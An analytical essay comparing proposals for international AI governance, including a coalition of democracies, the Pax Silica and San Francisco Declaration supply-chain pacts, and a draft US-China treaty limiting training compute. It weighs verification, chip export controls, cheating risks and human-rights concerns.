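Ryan thinks Amodei overlooks half the lesson of nuclear weapons. They led to alliances, but also to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. Inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, but a coalition of democracies would mainly give them access to countries that already trust one another.

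A defender of the coalition could answer that somebody has to make the inspection methods work first. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so democracies could test monitoring equipment in their own data centres and later offer other countries something that works. But allies might settle for checks that depend on trust, and China would then have no reason to accept them. If the founders want to admit rivals later, they should design the checks from the start for countries that don't trust them.

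Ryan instead proposes starting a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in AI. The states most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central part in setting the standards for testing and reporting. A body with broader legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He admits that verification has often failed, and cites the 2001 collapse of talks on inspecting biological weapons as a reason to start early.

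His plan has the same difficulty with powerful states. No UN body could restrict an American or Chinese model without that government's consent. An agreement that starts small can still gain wide acceptance. Washington and Moscow drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and almost every country joined. However, those two governments were rivals, and other states won changes before the text was final, including the article on disarmament. A coalition of democracies could easily give outside countries a similar role by letting them propose amendments to the safety standards before it adopted them.

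### Whether exclusion makes China stronger

The coalition's power to reward and punish depends on chips, so critics ask whether denying them to China just pushes it to make its own. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its largest chip programmes years before the American controls, and that Chinese developers still complain of shortages. It also reports that an executive at a Chinese cloud company said access to controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect.

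The timing shows that China wanted to be self-sufficient anyway, but the controls may still have strengthened that desire. When official Nvidia sales in China paused, Huawei gained customers it might otherwise have struggled to win. The controls have probably made China both more independent and, for now, weaker.

The coalition's founders lose little by waiting to offer China foreign chips if Huawei keeps falling further behind Nvidia, because the offer will become more attractive. But if Chinese companies learn to make enough memory and advanced chips, the offer will become worthless.

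Restricted chips also reach Chinese developers despite the controls. Anthropic cites a report in the *Financial Times* that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. US prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If developers can rent or smuggle the chips, their government has less reason to change its behaviour to get legal access. Checks on cloud customers would therefore make that access more valuable as a reward.

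Exclusion may also encourage rival institutions. China proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, several months before the United States launched its main AI supply-chain pact. The pact therefore can't have caused the proposal, though earlier export controls may have contributed. A coalition could survive a rival organisation, since countries such as Kenya already work with both sides. The damage would be greater if the two sides made countries choose between them.

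### Whether the founders would qualify

The United States does not yet meet the standards Amodei sets for others. Its agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it in bulk, a loophole he wants Congress to close. In November 2026 he was still proposing national legislation on testing frontier models.

One answer is that founders can agree to a standard on repression before they meet it, and that membership might give reformers at home a useful argument. This answer would be more convincing if the founders had to comply by a fixed date and faced the same penalties as everyone else. Otherwise, a government outside the agreement could reasonably conclude that the standard was meant to exclude China and did not apply to friends of the United States.

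### What the existing pacts require

The United States already leads a coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, the State Department launched it in December 2025 with eleven signatories, to compete with China on these supply chains. The declaration, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens by affirming the signatories' commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

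The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the aims as stronger supply chains, better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries as members, plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused. Membership does not appear to depend on democratic values. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Qatar and the Emirates among the members.

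On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, some of these governments signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists ten signatories: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Early reports counted nine. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising the *Financial Times*, left out Singapore and said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

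Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports, citing the State Department, that the signatories agreed to use a common framework to identify two kinds of asset that need protection. One is sensitive technology, including software, components and know-how, whose theft or transfer could give a hostile country a military, intelligence or economic advantage. The other is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their own national protections and proposed five working groups.

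The declaration does not name China. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) finds that it does not specify how governments will carry out the commitments. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, nevertheless calls the group an "exclusive small circle".

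The State Department's account of Pax Silica includes no requirement for governments to test AI models, report accidents or limit training. One working group will deal with the "security and resilience" of superintelligence, but the threats described are theft, disruption and hostile control of the supply chain, not dangerous behaviour by the models. Pax Silica therefore resembles the supply-chain part of Amodei's plan, but lacks the plan's common safety rules and its test on repression.

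Members could add safety duties later, and some of what they are building would help enforce them. The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on a system to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, though it had no confirmed contractor by mid-November, according to Bureaucracy Times. If the system worked, it might make chips harder to smuggle, and any limit on training would depend on knowing where the chips were. But the United States would have most influence over members such as Qatar and the Emirates before it approved chip shipments to them. Once those members were used to receiving chips without safety conditions, they would have less reason to accept any.

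## Should the United States and China agree first?

If the danger comes mainly from the least careful frontier developer, strict rules among democracies would not prevent a catastrophe that began in a Chinese laboratory. People who favor starting with an agreement between the United States and China therefore conclude that both countries must belong from the beginning, whatever each thinks of the other's politics.

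A longer American lead would only postpone the problem. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to extend the lead but expects dangerous abilities to spread eventually, because developers may be getting at least ten times as much out of the same training compute each year.

Scher and colleagues add that a coalition led by the two strongest AI powers could attract or pressure nearly every other country. Neither power could easily do that while the other offered an alternative.

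### A draft agreement led by two governments

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement based on this idea, with fifteen articles. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, and they think the halt might have to last decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council. Every decision to act would need both countries' approval, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The head of that body could change a training or chip limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the whole agreement by itself, while ordinary members could only suggest amendments.

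The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP has a stricter limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models. By mid-2025 developers had built between 50 and 100 models above the main limit. Many are open-weight, so the drafters saw no way to withdraw them and tried to prevent large improvements instead. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. This applies in every member country, so a French company training a model of this size in France would need approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector.

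Members would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models under constant monitoring, but if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

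Under the trade rules, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, so joining would free China from most of the current American restrictions on chips. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the council's consent, so Washington could continue to refuse them.

Limits on compute would fail if researchers kept finding ways to use less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. They would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, allows training across small, scattered clusters, or improves AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations that once did AI research.

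The draft has no article on how countries join and sets no conditions for membership. Taiwan would accept the rules without signing, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions and visa bans to sabotage by hackers and, as a last resort, military strikes on its hardware. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still face strikes afterwards.

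### What the draft says about repression

None of the draft's fifteen articles makes membership depend on how a government treats its citizens. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international controls as safeguards, though the draft doesn't oblige any government to adopt them at home.

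The agreement's closest thing to a rights clause protects whistleblowers. Members may not dismiss, threaten or imprison anyone who reports a hidden data centre in good faith, and must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. China would be promising not to jail a citizen who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project. That would be a remarkable concession if China kept its word. But the council decides whether a member has broken the agreement, and either China or the United States could block a finding against itself.

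The interviews could put some researchers at risk. A Chinese scientist who moved to Canada and criticised the Party, for example, could face questions there from Chinese officials while her parents still lived in China. The draft lets "the researcher's home state" oversee the interview, but doesn't say whether that would be Canada or China in her case.

### China's objection to second place

A government may share its rival's fear of AI and still refuse terms that keep it behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be prepared to threaten to hold back China's AI development ("throttling") to get a deal that restrains both countries.

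A deal's effect on China's position depends on what it limits. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months. If both countries agreed to develop at half speed, the terms would sound equal, but China would need sixteen months instead of eight to reach the present American level. A common ceiling would let Chinese developers catch up, because American developers would have to stop when they reached it.

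The draft by Scher and colleagues would cap new training well below the level of today's best models but let companies keep running those models. American companies would keep the strongest systems anyone had built, and Chinese companies could not legally train models as strong. A Chinese negotiator could see that as accepting second place for decades, unless the deal also gave China access to American models.

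For a threat to restrict China's access to AI computing power to work, the restrictions would have to hurt China and be reversible. IFP's figures suggest that Washington could still apply much more pressure. The United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but the United States has only about ten times as much available to use. China narrows the gap through approved purchases, smuggling, rented cloud services, and possibly chips that foreign factories make for Chinese front companies. Washington could threaten to close some of these routes, and promise to leave them open if China accepted limits that also bound American developers.

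In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) instead argues, like Sheehan, that safety talks should stay out of economic bargaining. She notes that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, has already warned that the talks could be another attempt to contain China. An open threat to throttle would seem to confirm that warning.

Pressure could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Even if he is right, China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was trying to leave it behind for good. Goldstein and Salib's approach would therefore be safer if the offer came before the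 pressure, in writing and with the same limits on both sides, so that Beijing knew exactly how to avoid the penalty.

### Smaller first steps

Two American think tanks have suggested less demanding ways to begin. In the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz urged the two governments to use their September talks to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. Agreed definitions would be useful even without limits, because an official who receives a warning through the new incident channel needs to know whether the sender means a minor fault or an emergency.

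IFP has a more detailed plan, centred on the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. It wants governments to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. Developers who crossed one of those thresholds would move chips and staff to safety work, defences or new uses for existing AI. In the talks with China, American officials would try to align the two countries' guidelines and discuss how each might check the other, including whether to use outside auditors. Meanwhile, the United States would build a data centre designed to be fully verifiable, and would learn something from it even if the talks failed.

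Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route, which they call hypothetical and not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most dangerous systems and give advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. Advance notice would be a better sign of serious intent than another declaration, because it would reveal some of each country's plans to its main competitor.

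### Cheating

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither government has to rely on the other's good faith. The plan still requires each side to be confident that the other is holding back, and that confidence is harder to get with AI than it was with missile silos.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China. Both countries gain if they pause together, but racing is also stable because a country that pauses alone leaves itself exposed. A pause lasts only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and they have less time when they are equally capable.

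Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of 1,000 H100s. At the training speed assumed in their draft, a cheat who hid one could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 12 days but would need much longer to build anything decisive. Repeating GPT-4's training would take nearly eight months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest in 2025, would take more than three years.

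Better algorithms would shorten that time. If the compute required fell to a third of its previous level each year, then after three years the same hidden cluster could match the 10²⁶ run in about six weeks. This is a good argument for restricting research, but that restriction is also the hardest part of the agreement to check, since a few people with ordinary computers might make the important discovery.

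The draft also makes inspections too easy to block. A surprise visit to a suspected site needs the whole council's consent, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its intelligence agencies and permanent access to declared sites, but it would be better to let each demand a fixed number of visits a year without the other's approval, as New START did.

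### Giving up the American lead

Opponents of an early deal can point out that the United States might soon have much more to bargain with. IFP thinks that tighter chip controls, better security and action against the copying of American models could, in the best case, extend the US lead from eight months to more than two years. An agreement signed now could give up the chance to build that longer lead.

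In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) doubt that American restraint would set the United States back so much. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have fewer advances to copy or steal. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, had earlier published a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic rules, but they now think it may be better to start with domestic rules.

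In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leading country that adopts safety rules first can make its own development safer but raise the risk to the whole world if the country behind keeps racing. Both arguments could be right, depending on how much of China's progress comes from American models. IFP cites a US industry estimate that stopping China from copying those models would add about seven months to the American lead. If that is accurate, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China considerably. But the estimate comes from companies that want government help against copying, and Chinese developers might learn to do without copying.

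A mutual limit removes this uncertainty because it restrains Chinese developers whether or not they copy. But the United States gives up the two-year lead it might otherwise have gained.

### Standing and power for an authoritarian government

A seat on the Executive Council would raise the standing of China's leaders at home and abroad. Foreign governments might also say less about Xinjiang or Hong Kong for fear of endangering the agreement. Human rights campaigners could fairly call both effects harmful.

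But China already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so another seat might add only a little to its prestige. The new powers in the draft are more troubling, because Chinese officials could veto medium-sized training runs in democratic countries and would see every declaration and inspection report the technical body received.

Defenders of a deal can answer that American presidents kept condemning Soviet repression while their inspectors were counting Soviet missiles. Negotiators could also make silence about abuses less likely by stating that criticizing a member's human rights record does not breach the agreement. They could forbid members to use inspection data for anything except checking compliance, and let researchers who had fled a country choose an interviewer from a different one. China might refuse some of these conditions, but they would not require the Party to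 change how it governs.

How much the objection matters also depends on the agreement. An incident hotline gives China almost no authority over anyone, so refusing one on grounds of legitimacy would give up a useful safeguard for little benefit. Joint control of a worldwide halt that might last for decades would give China far more authority, so the objection matters more there. The Shenzhen declaration, which includes a pledge to protect officials from international courts, shows why both kinds of agreement should exclude unrelated political promises.

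### Rules for everyone else

The other members would have few rights under the draft. They could attend a review conference every three years and suggest changes, which the council could ignore. France has its own developer of advanced models, Mistral, but would give up the right to train new ones and get no vote.

Countries that never joined would be worse off still, since members could attack their data centres. Scher and colleagues justify such attacks under the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that training a model is one. They also cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Those strikes led Iran to shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, which counts against using them as a model for an agreement that depends on inspection.

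Scher and colleagues reply that a single project anywhere could kill everyone, and that a small council can act faster than a large one. Speed matters in an emergency, but is a weaker reason to exclude other countries from permanent rule-making. The two powers could write a first draft, let other states vote on amendments, and keep a smaller body for urgent decisions. IFP offers a practical reason to involve other states early. American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing power in third countries, so inspectors will need those governments' help.

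### Whether either government wants a deal

Trump and Xi took different positions on AI at a meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told the other leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that the United States would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

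The contrast between Trump and Xi is smaller than it looks. Trump objected to global regulation, which doesn't rule out a deal between two governments. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that he also said he and Xi wanted to cooperate on safety rules. Xi's appeal was easy to make because he named no limit that China would accept and no site that it would open to inspectors.

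Influential people in both countries are wary of further cooperation. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts in Global Times who see both sides of the American debate about slowing down as trying to contain China. The same article reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union had slowly built up nuclear cooperation. The person replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

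Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the leaders might cooperate on its worst dangers. Nothing either leader said in November changes that. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to accept their plan. They hope leaders will change their minds when they understand the danger. An accident serious enough to frighten both governments might change their minds sooner, though it could also make each government suspect the other.

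### Two agreements and one supply of chips

The United States could make a limited safety agreement with China while accepting stricter duties with its democratic allies. The table shows one version.

| Subject | United States and China | Democracies | Possible collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Prompt warnings | Detailed technical reports | A warning to China might reveal an ally's secrets |
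| Testing | A few shared tests for extreme dangers | Outside testing, with power to block a release | Companies may press for the weaker standard |
| Rights | None | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Democracies may mute criticism to protect the talks |
| Chips | Access in return for monitoring | Tight controls on sales to China | The same chips cannot be both withheld and offered |

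IFP also recommends two diplomatic tracks, but both would involve China. Besides the talks with China, it wants the existing network of national AI institutes to work on guidelines and verification with China and other countries outside the network. A track limited to democracies could keep sensitive test questions within a smaller group and go further on rights.

Most of these conflicts look manageable. Allies could agree in advance what a warning may contain, and a clause could state that the bilateral standard is a minimum. Chips are a much harder problem. IFP wants the United States to talk to China while tightening controls on chips and the machines that make them, and argues that a larger lead would strengthen the American position. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a mixture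 of the two. A mixture could restrict China enough to make it hostile while leaving it enough chips to keep racing.

The two purposes can lead to opposite policies on rented chips. According to IFP, the White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Someone trying to preserve the American lead would cut off that access, but someone trying to verify a safety agreement might prefer to keep it, because inspectors could probably monitor a Chinese developer more easily in a Thai data centre than on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia.

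American law could make a bargain even harder. IFP supports bills that would write some of the chip controls into statute. This would make a threat to maintain them more believable, but it might prevent a president from lifting them in return for Chinese limits. Allies such as the Netherlands and South Korea would also have a grievance if they accepted lost sales for the sake of common security and Washington then traded the restrictions away for something it wanted from Beijing. To run both tracks, the administration would have to agree beforehand with Congress and its allies on which controls it could offer to relax and what China would have to do first.
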